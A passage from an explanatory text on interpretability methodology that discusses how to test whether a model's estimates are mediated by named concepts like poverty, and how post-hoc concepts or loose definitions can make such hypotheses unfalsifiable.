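An effect that bypasses every measured concept would be the most damaging result. A defender could reply that the researchers had captured only part of the concept, but this would be much less convincing if holding the same component fixed cancelled the repair's effect on the model's poverty ratings and not on its estimates of the share of graduates. The model would then have a judgment of poverty but not use it when estimating education.

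A component that works for education but not for house prices would be weaker evidence, since the model might rely on other concepts for prices. If the repair doesn't change the estimate at all, the test provides no evidence for or against the hypothesis, because there is no effect to divide.

### Adding concepts afterwards

If the estimate still rises to 0.37 with all three concepts held fixed, a defender could propose that the model uses a fourth concept, such as "pride of ownership", and search the hidden states for a direction that accounts for the remaining 0.07. The search would probably succeed, just as a probe with 2,560 weights can fit random labels. In the extreme case, holding all 2,560 numbers fixed at every position in a layer would return the estimate to 0.30 and make the mediated share 100%, whether or not the model has any concepts.

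The hypothesis also cannot be refuted if "concept" can mean anything. For example, if "well-kept façade" counts as a high-level concept, even a model that used only separate cues would pass the test.

Researchers can guard against this by comparing the listed concepts with the same number of random directions and accepting only concepts that people can rate consistently without knowing which feature was edited. "Pride of ownership" might still be a good idea, but it would be a new hypothesis that needs its own ratings, new districts and a prediction about a feature other than façades, such as gardens.
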